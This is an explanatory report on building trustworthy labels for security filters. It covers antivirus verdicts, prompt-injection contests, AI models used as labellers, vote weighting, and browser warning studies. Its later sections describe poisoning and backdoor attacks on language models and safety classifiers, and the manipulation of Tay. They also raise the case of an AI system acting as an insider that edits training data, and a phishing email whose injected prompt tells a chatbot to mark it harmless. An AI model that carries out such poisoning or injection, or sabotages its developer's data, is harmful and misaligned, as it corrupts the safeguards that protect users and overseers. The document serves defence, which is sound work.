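A stable label can still be wrong. To test accuracy, the researchers made 120 malicious files by obfuscating known ransomware, which means scrambling its code so that outsiders can't easily read it. They scrambled 80 harmless programs the same way. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the harmless programs, and a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. For 95% of the "malware" labels to be correct, the researchers had to require flags from 45 to 55 engines, which caught only about half of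 the malware. When the harmless programs were unscrambled, any threshold from 2 to 15 engines worked well. The test is small and uses only four ransomware families, but honest companies also scramble their code to protect it from copying.

Researchers often settle on four flags, which *MH-1M* (2025) recommends for Android apps. Raising the threshold from four to ten flags removes 58% of the apps labelled as malware in *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android apps from 2013 to 2025. *RawMal-TF* (2025) gave up labelling malware through VirusTotal because the free service allowed too few requests.

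### Attack contests

Prompt injections have no equivalent of VirusTotal's long record, so AI companies pay people to produce them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which 464 participants attacked 13 models over two weeks, and 8,648 of their 67,634 submissions succeeded. Labelling is easy in such a contest because the organisers define success in advance. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, software checked whether the agent had carried out both the user's task and the attacker's.

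Contest rules also shape the data. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, but criminals have little reason to keep their prompts short. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) reuses entries from a 2023 contest whose players had to make a model output a fixed phrase. The researchers replaced the phrase with random strings, presumably because a detector would otherwise learn to look for it. Contest entries also include few of the legitimate emails and web pages that a filter must learn to let through.

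Some contest organisers keep their best data private. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) releases all its contest entries with annotations, and notes that another contest had published only part of its lower-quality attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a 2025 contest whose organisers used a strict AI judge to pick 4,700 attacks for a private test, which they plan to refresh through later contests. Contests are now frequent enough to supply fresh labels. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one series ran in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then in April, June, July and August. AI developers are also sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on agents as customers use them, which should produce more realistic examples.

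### AI models as labellers

*Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5, a language model that is now outdated, labelled text better than hired annotators on four of five kinds of task, at about a twentieth of the cost. These were ordinary tasks in which nobody was trying to fool the labeller.

Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026), in *GuardPhish*, had five open models label 70,015 prompts, about half of which asked for help with phishing. Each prompt got the majority label, and five human experts decided 2,889 cases where the models reached no consensus. (Five yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so some models probably gave no usable answer in those cases.) The models missed only 0.8% to 4% of the phishing requests. But two flagged 21% and 26% of the harmless prompts, and the other three flagged 5% to 6%.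 Many of these false alarms were questions about defence, such as how to recognise an address that imitates Amazon's.

Mishra and colleagues report near-perfect agreement among the models, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when models tend to make the same mistakes. They scored each model mostly against labels that the five models chose together, so an error shared by three of them would count as correct. AI models also wrote the prompts, which may be easier to sort than what real users type.

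The same tendency to over-label appears in *PsyScam* (2025), which covers the psychological tricks in scam reports written by victims. A model proposed labels for the tricks in each report, and people then removed the excess ones. This suits a model that flags too much, because a person can check a proposed label faster than they can search a whole report. It wouldn't suit a model that misses attacks, because nobody would look at the items it passed.

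Before relying on a model to label inputs, a company can have an expert label a sample, then check whether the model or an ordinary annotator agrees with the expert more often, as *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests. The sample should include plenty of security training material and other legitimate text about attacks.

### Combining the votes

Suppose five people vote on a link, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

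10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

A majority vote of five fairly good judges is right 94.2% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when most voters are wrong. If a fake page fools 60% of people, a majority of five will be right about it only 32% of the time, and adding voters would lower that figure further.

Raters' votes should be weighted by skill. The best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). A rater who is right 95% of the time gets log 19 = 2.94, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one who guesses at random gets 0. The strongest rater therefore outweighs three of the 70% raters, whose weights add up to 2.54, but not four. Because the weights are logarithms of odds, adding them is the same as multiplying odds in Bayes' rule, and the base rate enters the sum as one more term.

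Many raters are better at one kind of judgement than the other, so their two answers need separate weights. For example, if an antivirus engine catches 60% of malware and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless files, a flag raises the odds that a file is malware by a factor of 120, while the absence of a flag lowers them by a factor of only about 2.5.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

To set the weights, a company needs to know how accurate each rater is, but it doesn't have the correct answers to check them against. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) solved this problem for errors in patient records by using the pattern of agreement among the raters.

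Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each judge the same 100 links.

| Votes | Links |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 47 |
| Ada disagrees with the other two | 11 |
| Ben disagrees with the other two | 21 |
| Cleo disagrees with the other two | 21 |

Ada agrees with Ben on 68 links and with Cleo on 68, but Ben and Cleo agree with each other on only 58. If their mistakes are independent, two raters with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). This can be rewritten as

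2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The three pairs give three equations, with left sides of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16. If all three raters do better than chance, the only solution is that Ada is right 95% of the time and Ben and Cleo are each right 70% of the time.

With many raters and gaps in the votes, nobody can solve the equations so neatly. Dawid and Skene's procedure instead improves a first guess step by step:

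1. Take the majority's answer for each link as a first guess.
2. Score each rater against these answers. Ada gets 89%, and Ben and Cleo get 79%.
3. Use these scores as weights to work out how likely each answer is. On the 11 links where Ada stands alone, she now has a 36% chance of being right.
4. Score the raters again, counting each answer by its probability, and go back to step 3 until the numbers stop changing.

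By the third round, Ada's answer on those 11 links is slightly more likely to be right than the other answer. The scores eventually settle at 95%, 70% and 70%, and Ada's chance of being right on the 11 links rises to 78%. The final weights label 95% of the links correctly, compared with about 89% for simple majority voting. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". Their full version estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake, as the antivirus engine requires. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) applies the method to AI models as raters and also describes an extension that allows some items to be harder than others.

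The method assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. If Cleo copies Ben, they agree on every link, and the equations give both of them an accuracy of 100% and Ada one of 68%, because the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) warns that Dawid and Skene's method can lose accuracy when its assumptions fail, while majority voting is less sensitive to such failures.

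Antivirus engines copy one another. Zhu and colleagues found six engines that gave nearly identical verdicts over time on 98% of files. Some companies license another's engine, and some products change their verdicts soon after others do. *Better Malware Ground Truth* reports that a method of this kind predicted later verdicts on 279,327 programs better than any rule that simply counts flags. Zhu and colleagues object that the method treats the engines as independent.

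*ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) corrects for known copying between antivirus engines by counting related engines as one vote. The tool names a malicious file's family, the group of files that come from the same source code. It processed about 40 million files and was 8 and 12 percentage points more accurate than the previous best tool on two test collections. It can't correct for relationships that nobody knows about. *AndroTruth* (2025), which checked 8,172 Android malware samples against experts' reports, uses the term "misleading consensus" for cases where automatic tools agree on the wrong family.

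Voting also makes sense only if all the raters are answering the same question. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three scanners on 67,453 skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one scanner and 1.3% by all three. Of the skills that the registry had judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. VirusTotal looks for malware in the code that comes with a skill, while SkillSpector reports risks more generally. A majority vote would discard most of the scanners' warnings, so a product should treat them as separate findings.

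### Which items should go to an expert

Joyce and colleagues note that a full analysis of one malware sample can take an analyst hours or even days. Miller and colleagues therefore treated expert reviews as a fixed daily budget and labelled the rest automatically, in this order:

1. If enough antivirus products flag a program, label it malicious.
2. If the current detector gives it a very high score, label it malicious.
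3. Of the programs left over, send those with the highest scores to the expert until the budget runs out.
4. Label everything else harmless.

The third step sends the highest-scoring programs for review, whereas the usual advice is to review those the detector is least sure of. Without a review, any program left at this step would be labelled harmless, so a review changes the training data only if it finds malware, which is most likely among the highest scores. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the full method caught 17 percentage points more malware than the usual approach with the same budget.

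Without expert reviews, the detector caught 72% of malware at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Ten reviews a day raised this to 77%, and 80 a day to 89%. The first ten daily reviews added half a point each, and the next 70 added less than 0.2 points each. If the experts caught only 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless programs, the detector with 80 reviews a day would still reach 82%.

Miller and colleagues simulated the expert in this experiment by revealing the later antivirus verdicts, and a real analyst would sometimes disagree with those verdicts. Real reviews would also take a lot of work. If each took four hours, 80 a day would need 40 analysts and ten a day would need five, though deciding only whether a file is malicious may take less time than a full analysis.

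The same reasoning gives a rule for other products. Send an expert the items with the largest value of

q × n × c

where q is the chance that the review will change the label, n is the number of items that will share the new label, and c is the cost of each wrong one. A link that appears in 500 emails and has a 5% chance of being mislabelled scores 25c. A single odd file with a 50% chance scores 0.5c. The rule favours one review per campaign, which would have spared PhishTank's volunteers most of their votes. It also sends a decision to block a major bank's website to an expert, because c is so large.

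The rule takes q from the current filter, so it misses attacks that the filter scores as harmless. A company should therefore keep part of the budget for items drawn at random. Reviewing four random items a day, or 120 a month, gives a 91% chance that the month's sample includes at least one example of an attack that makes up 2% of traffic. Examples of rarer attacks will mostly have to come from user reports.

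Experts also disagree, partly because definitions are vague. Some PhishTank moderators counted sites that recruit people to launder stolen money as phishing, and others didn't. Written definitions help with such cases. The annotators for *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models* (2026) discussed each disagreement and dropped the sample if they couldn't settle it. Dropping disputed samples makes the test set cleaner but probably easier, since those samples are the hard ones. A company that tests its filter this way should report how many items it dropped alongside the score.

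### Noticing that labels have gone stale

A filter whose labels are months out of date can still look excellent in tests that use labels that didn't exist when it had to decide. Miller and colleagues found that the same detector caught 91% of malware at a false alarm rate of 0.5% when trained with the final labels, but 72% when trained with the labels available at the time. A company can run this comparison on its own data if it stores the date of every label and keeps the old label when a new one replaces it. PhishTank overwrote its old decisions, so Moore and Clayton discovered the reversals only by checking the records repeatedly.

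The gap between the two results shows how much harm late labels do, but it takes months to measure. Rechecking old labels gives an earlier sign. Suppose a company has someone recheck 400 three-month-old labels each month. If 8 of them change one month and 24 the next, the share of wrong labels has risen from 2% to 6%, which is too large a rise to put down to chance. For antivirus verdicts, the company should count only changes that last several days, or temporary changes will obscure the lasting ones.

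A third sign is the share of user reports that turn out to be real attacks and resemble nothing in the labelled data. If this share rises, attackers have switched to methods the filter was not trained on, and experts should review those reports next.

In Miller and colleagues' data, the gains from retraining more often began to shrink once the interval was down to around two weeks. The data covers malware from 2013 and 2014, and attackers who can use AI agents to rewrite their tools may now change them faster. A company can find its own interval by replaying last year's data with weekly, fortnightly and monthly retraining, using only the labels it had at the time of each retraining.

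## Protecting the labels from attackers

The raters in the earlier calculations made mistakes but were honest. But anyone can vote on PhishTank, upload a file to VirusTotal or mark an email as "not spam", including phishers, malware authors and spammers. Suppose again that five people vote on a link and honest voters are right 80% of the time. If two of the five work for the phisher and always vote wrong, the majority is right only when all three honest voters are, which happens 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time.

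| Voters working for the attacker | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 81.9% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 51.2% | 91.4% |
| 3 | 0% | 79.7% |

A larger panel helps only if the attacker can't increase their share of it. Someone who can register two accounts can usually register five, and five colluders bring the panel of 11 down to 26%. Dawid and Skene's method can make things worse, because it estimates workers' accuracy from how often they agree, so colluders can score highly.

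### What attackers have tried

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes from experience at Google that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how many accounts were involved or how far the filter moved, so the post is good evidence that spammers try this but not that it works.

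Attackers also use reports against honest people. In 2017 users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app to push it down the rankings in two app stores. Sellers on black markets discuss how to use Google to get rid of a competitor. Other attackers buy fake likes for an innocent person's photo, hoping Google will punish that person or lose track of the real culprits. Bursztein therefore advises companies never to penalise anyone based on reports alone.

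MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contains a possible case of poisoning through VirusTotal. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples within a short time, all of which had the same compile time and shared 74% to 98% of their code. The uploader had used a tool that rewrites a program's code to produce variants of a single file. Most of the variants would not run, yet several antivirus vendors began to classify them as the ransomware. A detector trained on those verdicts would have learned to classify broken files as ransomware.

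The entry names no attacker or motive and cites no public report. The uploader may have meant to corrupt the vendors' data, or may have been testing whether the variants got past antivirus engines. Raff and colleagues, who found no real poisoning by outsiders, drew most of their cases from this catalogue, but their rule of dropping entries without a detailed reference would have excluded this one. The Gmail attempts are stronger evidence of poisoning.

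Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which went online in March 2016, learned from its Twitter conversations without a separate labelling step. According to MITRE ATLAS, 4chan users coordinated to send it abuse and used a "repeat after me" command that made it say anything they typed. These messages also became training data, and Tay began to produce similar language unprompted in conversations with other people. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours.

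Paid labellers can also misuse their access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, and used models outside their assigned work. The article does not report that they falsified labels, but Anthropic admitted that an earlier risk report had not considered its human feedback platforms as a source of risk.

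### How little poisoned data can be enough

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. Recent work on language models found that larger training sets are not safer against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The 1% figure suggests otherwise, because an attacker would have to supply more data to make up 1% of a larger set.

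The largest of these studies, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by Souly, Rando and colleagues, came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in October 2025. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were not enough. With 250, models of every size learned the backdoor and otherwise behaved normally, although the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter models' training text.

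This is probably because the trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so more ordinary text gives the model no evidence against the association. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on example requests and responses, with the responses serving as labels. Here the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

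The first experiment assumes an attacker who can publish web pages that a developer will later collect. The second assumes someone who can get false examples into the fine-tuning data, for instance by infiltrating a contractor. The researchers say that nobody has studied the feasibility of this as closely as that of the first attack. Anthropic argues that getting chosen text into the training data is a bigger obstacle to attackers than the number of documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the realistic training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

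Later training may remove much of the damage from poisoned pretraining data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that planted comments favouring one of two named entities in public discussions. When the comments made up 0.1% of the training text, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction training, the gap fell to 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. These models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment measured a shift in preference rather than a backdoor, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

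Anthropic's constitutional classifiers read requests to a chatbot and block dangerous ones. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) built a filter for biological threats on an open model and trained it on about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. They added 0, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned examples and ran each combination three times. At every dataset size, 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor that nearly always worked. When they tried the attack on data like that of Anthropic's internal filter, 32 poisoned examples got 67 of 100 dangerous requests past the filter and 128 got all 100 past. They ran each of these tests only once.

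This attack assumes that an insider, who could be an employee or an AI system working against the company, can edit the training set. On the open model, the backdoored filters were clearly worse at stopping harmful requests wrapped in a deceptive message, which testers might notice. But when the training set also contained correctly labelled prompt injections, the filters often lost little or none of this ability, so testers could miss the backdoor. Bowers and colleagues recommend restricting who can access the data.

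Outsiders have less control but may not need much. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) found that one ordinary user, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, could plant false financial news in a model that learns from user feedback, and that the change affected all users. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) assumed an outsider who can't touch the labels. It found that as few as 18 poisoned submissions can supply 1% of the 6,000 samples used to retrain a safety classifier, which is enough to cause severe errors.

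A reviewer who samples the training set must read about 9% of it, whatever its size, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 32 poisoned examples. For 33,000 examples, that means reading about 2,950, which would take one person a few weeks and helps only if they recognise the bad example. For Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, the share is only 1.2%, but 1.2% of the largest model's training text is about 3 billion tokens (word fragments), far too much for people to read.

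### Limits, test questions and earned weight

A limit on each account is easy to add and a sensible place to start. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples that one user can contribute, or giving each further report less weight. If an account's nth report counts as 1/n of a report, a thousand reports from one account add up to about 7.5. An attacker can get around this by spreading the reports across many accounts, because ten reports from each of 100 accounts add up to about 293. Bursztein says such limits are a major reason for the black market in accounts and internet addresses. A company should therefore also limit groups of accounts that share a network or signed up together, though this will sometimes penalise a university or an office.

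Setting the same limit for every account would discard many of the best reports on a site like PhishTank, where the most active submitters were far more reliable than people who submitted only one address. The limit should also be a number of examples rather than a share of the data. A rule that no account may supply more than 1% of a 33,000-example training set allows 330 examples, about ten times as many as Bowers and colleagues needed.

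The next defense is to mix questions with known answers into each rater's work and drop raters who do badly. The simulated phishing emails in Lain and colleagues' study could serve the same purpose for employees who report phishing. Known-answer questions stop scripts, careless raters and people who click at random for the money. They also take up honest raters' time, and a short test removes some good raters by accident.

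| Test | Guessers who pass | Raters with 80% accuracy who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 8 right out of 10 | 5% | 68% |
| 6 right out of 10 | 38% | 97% |
| 28 right out of 40 | 1% | 96% |

Forty questions separate the two groups well, but a volunteer who votes on three links a month is unlikely to answer that many. An attacker can pass by voting honestly on everything except the one link they care about. Attackers can also share answers between accounts, so the company needs to keep adding new questions.

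Weighting each vote by the account's record of correct answers makes an attacker wait. A new account's vote counts for almost nothing, so nobody can register 50 accounts in the morning and win a vote in the afternoon. But the company also gives little weight to reports from honest newcomers, even when they're the first to see a new scam. Spammers are also well placed to build a good record, because they know exactly which messages are spam. They can report their competitors' campaigns, or their own old ones, for a few months and then use the trust they've built up to cast one false vote.

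That vote could carry a lot of weight. With the log-odds weights from the previous section, a rater who has been right 95% of the time outweighs three raters who have each been right 70% of the time. If the company caps every weight at that of an 80% rater, which is log 4 = 1.39, any two of the three can outvote the trusted account, since their weights add up to 1.69. The cap reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary items, so it makes most sense where a wrong label would be especially harmful. A company should also watch for stolen accounts among its most trusted raters, especially where a few people cast most of the votes, as on PhishTank.

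### Keeping raters independent

Asking several raters about each item makes infiltration harder, as Raff and colleagues point out, but it matters who picks the items. Suppose ten of a site's 1,000 raters work for a phisher. If raters choose what to vote on, all ten can vote on the phisher's link. If the site assigns five raters to each link at random, only about one link in 1,000 gets two or more of the ten. The phisher needs a far larger share of the raters to gain much. With 20% of them, the phisher would have two or more raters on 26% of panels and a majority on 6%.

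Random assignment costs money because every label needs several raters, and it slows down volunteers who would rather vote on what interests them. It also doesn't work for reports of private email, which only the recipients have seen. For these reports, the company can pass a sample of the messages to its own staff if its privacy rules allow it.

Raters can stop being independent without colluding. Paid annotators who earn a fixed sum per item have an incentive to paste each one into a chatbot and copy the answer. If three out of five use the same chatbot, its answer always wins the majority vote. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, the majority is too, so the company pays five people and gets the accuracy of a single rater. An attacker can exploit this without opening an account, because a phishing email might contain a prompt injection that tells the chatbot to call the message harmless.

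Test questions are a weak defence against annotators who copy answers from a chatbot, since the chatbot may answer them as well as a person would. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying. Two annotators who work independently and are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions will make the same mistake on about 4 out of 100. If they both copy a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, they will share about 20 mistakes. Honest annotators also share mistakes on items that fool nearly everyone, so a company should ask about a large overlap before it stops paying anyone. Annotators who copy can avoid detection by switching chatbots or changing a few answers at random.

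It may be better to remove annotators' temptation to submit AI labels as their own. A company that wants AI labels can run the model itself for much less than it pays annotators, record which labels came from it, and count them as one vote. It can then ask people for something harder to copy blindly, such as calling the sender or opening the link in a protected browser and describing what happens. People will still use chatbots to write the description, but the check takes more effort to fake.

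### Signing, delaying and undoing labels

The measures so far concern the person giving the label. Raff and colleagues propose protecting the record afterwards with a digital signature on each item and its label. When someone labels an email, the labelling system signs the pair with a secret key, and the training program later checks every signature. If an intruder changes either the email or the label, the check fails. This would stop an insider like the one Bowers and colleagues imagine, if the insider can edit the dataset but can't use the key.

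A signature on each pair doesn't reveal whether somebody has deleted or duplicated whole records, so the company should also sign the complete list. Honest reporters will hardly notice the signing, although a key for each labeller ties every judgement to a person, which some volunteers will dislike. Raff and colleagues describe two methods an attacker would have to turn to instead, both of which leave every signature valid. The attacker could get hired as a labeller, or could alter items before anyone labels them, so that the labels are correct but the data still misleads the model.

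Delaying new labels before they reach training gives the company time to notice that something is wrong. The "not spam" reports in a campaign like those against Gmail come in bursts, and a week later the company may have identified many of the accounts as fake. Tay had no such delay, so its users got their results the same day. But delay also makes a filter less accurate. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, even a week's wait for correct labels lowered the share of malware caught by at least 8 percentage points. A company can limit the loss by holding back only suspicious labels, such as new accounts' reports that would make the filter more lenient. An honest user who rescues a newsletter from the spam folder would then still get it in the inbox, and only the report's effect on other people's mail would be delayed.

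The delay helps only if the company uses it to run checks. Bursztein suggests running the newly trained filter alongside the current one on the same traffic, without letting it act, and comparing their decisions. If the new filter suddenly passes a group of messages that the old one blocked, someone should find out whose labels caused the change. Bursztein also recommends a "golden dataset" of attacks and normal content that every new version must classify correctly before release. An attacker can evade the comparison by shifting the filter slightly each week, so it should include a version from several months ago. Neither check is likely to find a backdoor, because the test messages won't contain the trigger.

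When these defences fail, the company has to remove the attacker's labels. Raff and colleagues note that once labels are signed, an attacker can affect only new data, so an older copy remains trustworthy. Returning to that copy is quick but discards every honest label added since, and Miller and colleagues' results suggest that the filter will then miss more new malware. If each label carries its date and the account it came from, the company can instead remove only the suspect accounts' labels and retrain on the rest. This takes longer, so the company may want to run the old filter for a few days while the new one trains.

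When an attacker poisons slowly, it is hard to tell which copy is the last clean one. The attacker might even want a rollback, if the old filter is weak against the messages they plan to send next. For a large language model, rolling back past the poison may mean repeating much of the training, which few companies can afford. Souly and colleagues tried continuing to train a poisoned model on clean text instead. The backdoor faded slowly, and the rate depended on how they had inserted it, though they couldn't explain why.

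## Designing warnings and approval requests

Users have to make a judgement when a browser warns that a page looks like phishing or an agent requests approval to run a command. Such a prompt is worth showing only if the user has information that the system lacks and can act on it. For example, "Did you order from this supplier?" is a good question for a mail filter to show a clerk, because the clerk knows whether the firm placed an order, which is information that the filter lacks. "This message failed an authentication check. Open it anyway?" is a bad question because the clerk is less equipped than the filter to interpret the check.

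Browsers roughly follow this rule. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, explain that a browser that is certain of an attack shows an error page the user can't bypass, while one that could be mistaken shows a warning the user can dismiss. Some of these warnings concern SSL, which encrypts a connection and checks a website's identity. The check can fail because someone is intercepting the traffic or because the site's owner forgot to renew a certificate. Here the user may know something useful, such as that the connection runs through an airport's public Wi-Fi, or that the page belongs to their own printer.

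Users usually have no useful information to add when a browser warns them about malware or phishing. Both browsers in the study used Google's list of dangerous sites, which was so rarely wrong that Akhawe and Felt considered the ideal share of users who continue past these warnings to be close to zero. The browsers still let users continue because the list is occasionally wrong.

### Passive and blocking warnings

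A passive warning appears beside the user's task, while a blocking warning interrupts it until the user makes a choice. To compare the two, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, invited 60 people to what they described as a study of online shopping. Participants used their own email accounts and credit cards to buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap gadget through eBay. After each purchase, the experimenter sent a phishing email in the shop's name, saying that the order would be cancelled unless the buyer followed a link.

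| Warning on the fake page | Participants | Followed a phishing link | Entered their details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, blocking | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, blocking | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The passive warning did no better than no warning. It was a small box that could take five seconds to appear, and anyone who was typing when it appeared closed it by accident. Six of the ten participants missed it this way at least once, and two of them never saw it.

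Internet Explorer's blocking warning did worse than Firefox's, probably because it looked like the browser's much more common SSL warnings. Half of the people who saw it said they recognised it, compared with a fifth for Firefox's. People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it and more likely to ignore it. One participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those". Another reasoned that a warning with an option to continue couldn't be very serious.

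A warning can protect people who don't understand it. Two Internet Explorer users closed the window without reading the warning and clicked the link in the email again, doing this four or five times before concluding that the site was broken. They were safe because closing the window meant leaving the page. About a third of the people who heeded a warning still believed that the email was genuine and that they had just lost their order.

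The groups were small, and participants used the browser they already had, so Firefox users may have been more careful people. That could explain part of the gap between the two blocking warnings, but it is less likely to explain the gap between the passive and blocking versions within Internet Explorer.

### What people do with real warnings

Laboratory studies can make people look careless about security warnings. In one study that Akhawe and Felt cite, over 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt therefore recorded how users responded to 25.4 million real warnings in Firefox and Chrome in the spring and early summer of 2013. The table gives the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue.

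| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These results contradict the common belief that users ignore all security warnings. The data come from people who had agreed to share usage statistics. The Firefox SSL figure comes from only about 11,000 warnings, shown to people testing early versions of the browser.

Part of the 37-point gap between the SSL warnings comes from how often each browser asked, rather than from the design of Chrome's warning. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site with a faulty certificate and visits another such site nine times. For the same behavior, Firefox records one click-through in two warnings (50%) and Chrome records nine in ten (90%). Chrome also didn't let users past the warning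 on some important sites, such as PayPal's. If users would have turned back on all of those sites, this restriction could account for up to 15 of the 37 points.

The speed of the decisions suggests that many users barely read the SSL warning. In Chrome, 47% of users who continued past the warning decided within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left decided within 3.5 seconds. Users also rarely asked for more information. They clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details".

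Users responded to the information in a warning's main text. Chrome named the particular fault there, and click-through ranged from 57.4% for an expired certificate to 81.8% for one from an unrecognised issuer. Firefox named the fault only in a later dialog, where users confirmed 80% to 88% of the time for every common fault. The comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that a fact that should change the user's decision belongs in the first lines of a warning.

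### Wording, default choices and the hidden way past

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues put a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome to test how much of the gap in click-through rates between the two browsers was due to design. Over ten days in August 2013, they randomly assigned users to one of seven versions of the warning and recorded 130,754 warnings. Users clicked through 67.9% of Chrome's own warnings and 56.1% of the copies. After allowing for Firefox's extra confirmation dialog, which the copy lacked, they attribute between a third and a half of the gap to design.

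Most of the individual design changes tested on Chrome's SSL warning had little effect. Adding a picture of a policeman raised click-through by one percentage point, and a picture of a criminal lowered it by 1.4 points. Removing the human figure from a copy of Firefox's warning made no difference, nor did restyling the copy in Google's colours. An extra step deterred almost no one, since 98% of the people who clicked "I Understand the Risks" also clicked the button that this revealed. Akhawe and Felt had already found that Chrome's malware and phishing warnings, which took two clicks to dismiss, had higher click-through than Firefox's, which took one. They suggest that people make one decision when they see a warning and then carry it out. However, about 15% of the people who reached Firefox's last SSL dialog did not continue, perhaps because it contained new information.

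A second experiment, *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015), tested wording separately from visual design. The old Chrome warning said the server had "presented a certificate issued by an entity that is not trusted". The new text said "Your connection is not private" and warned that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit cards. The new design made the safe choice a bright blue button and the unsafe one a plain grey link that appeared only after a click on "Advanced".

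| Version | Users who turned back |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design, grey background | 58.3% |
| New text, new design, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording added about one percentage point to the share of users who turned back at the warning, and the new design added 26. After Google released the grey version, that share rose from 37% to 62%, and four months later it was still 61%.

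Hiding the way past the warning may have contributed more here than the extra click did in the earlier experiment. People who want to continue can easily see that "I Understand the Risks" will let them, while "Advanced" gives no hint that they can. The experiment changed the button, the link and the layout together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Felt and colleagues worried that some people would think they couldn't continue and would switch to another browser. They monitored Chrome's help forum for such complaints and found none, though people who had already switched would have had little reason to complain there.

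Users followed the new warning but didn't understand it much better than the old one. In a survey with 7,537 responses, 49.2% of those who saw the new text correctly answered that the danger was someone reading their email, not malware, up from 37.7% with the old text. The question had two answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. When asked what a hacker might see if they ignored an SSL warning on a bank's website, most people chose "All of the above", which included documents on their own computer.

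When a warning steers people who don't understand the choice, its value depends on how accurately the system detects attacks. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings were caused by real attacks. Suppose 1 SSL warning in 100 comes from a real attack, and people respond the same way to real and false warnings. Out of 10,000 warnings, the new design would then protect about 27 more people who are under attack and turn away about 2,700 more who are not. That may be acceptable if the visit can wait, and it pushes website owners to repair their certificates. It would be a poor trade-off for warnings on an accounts department's email.

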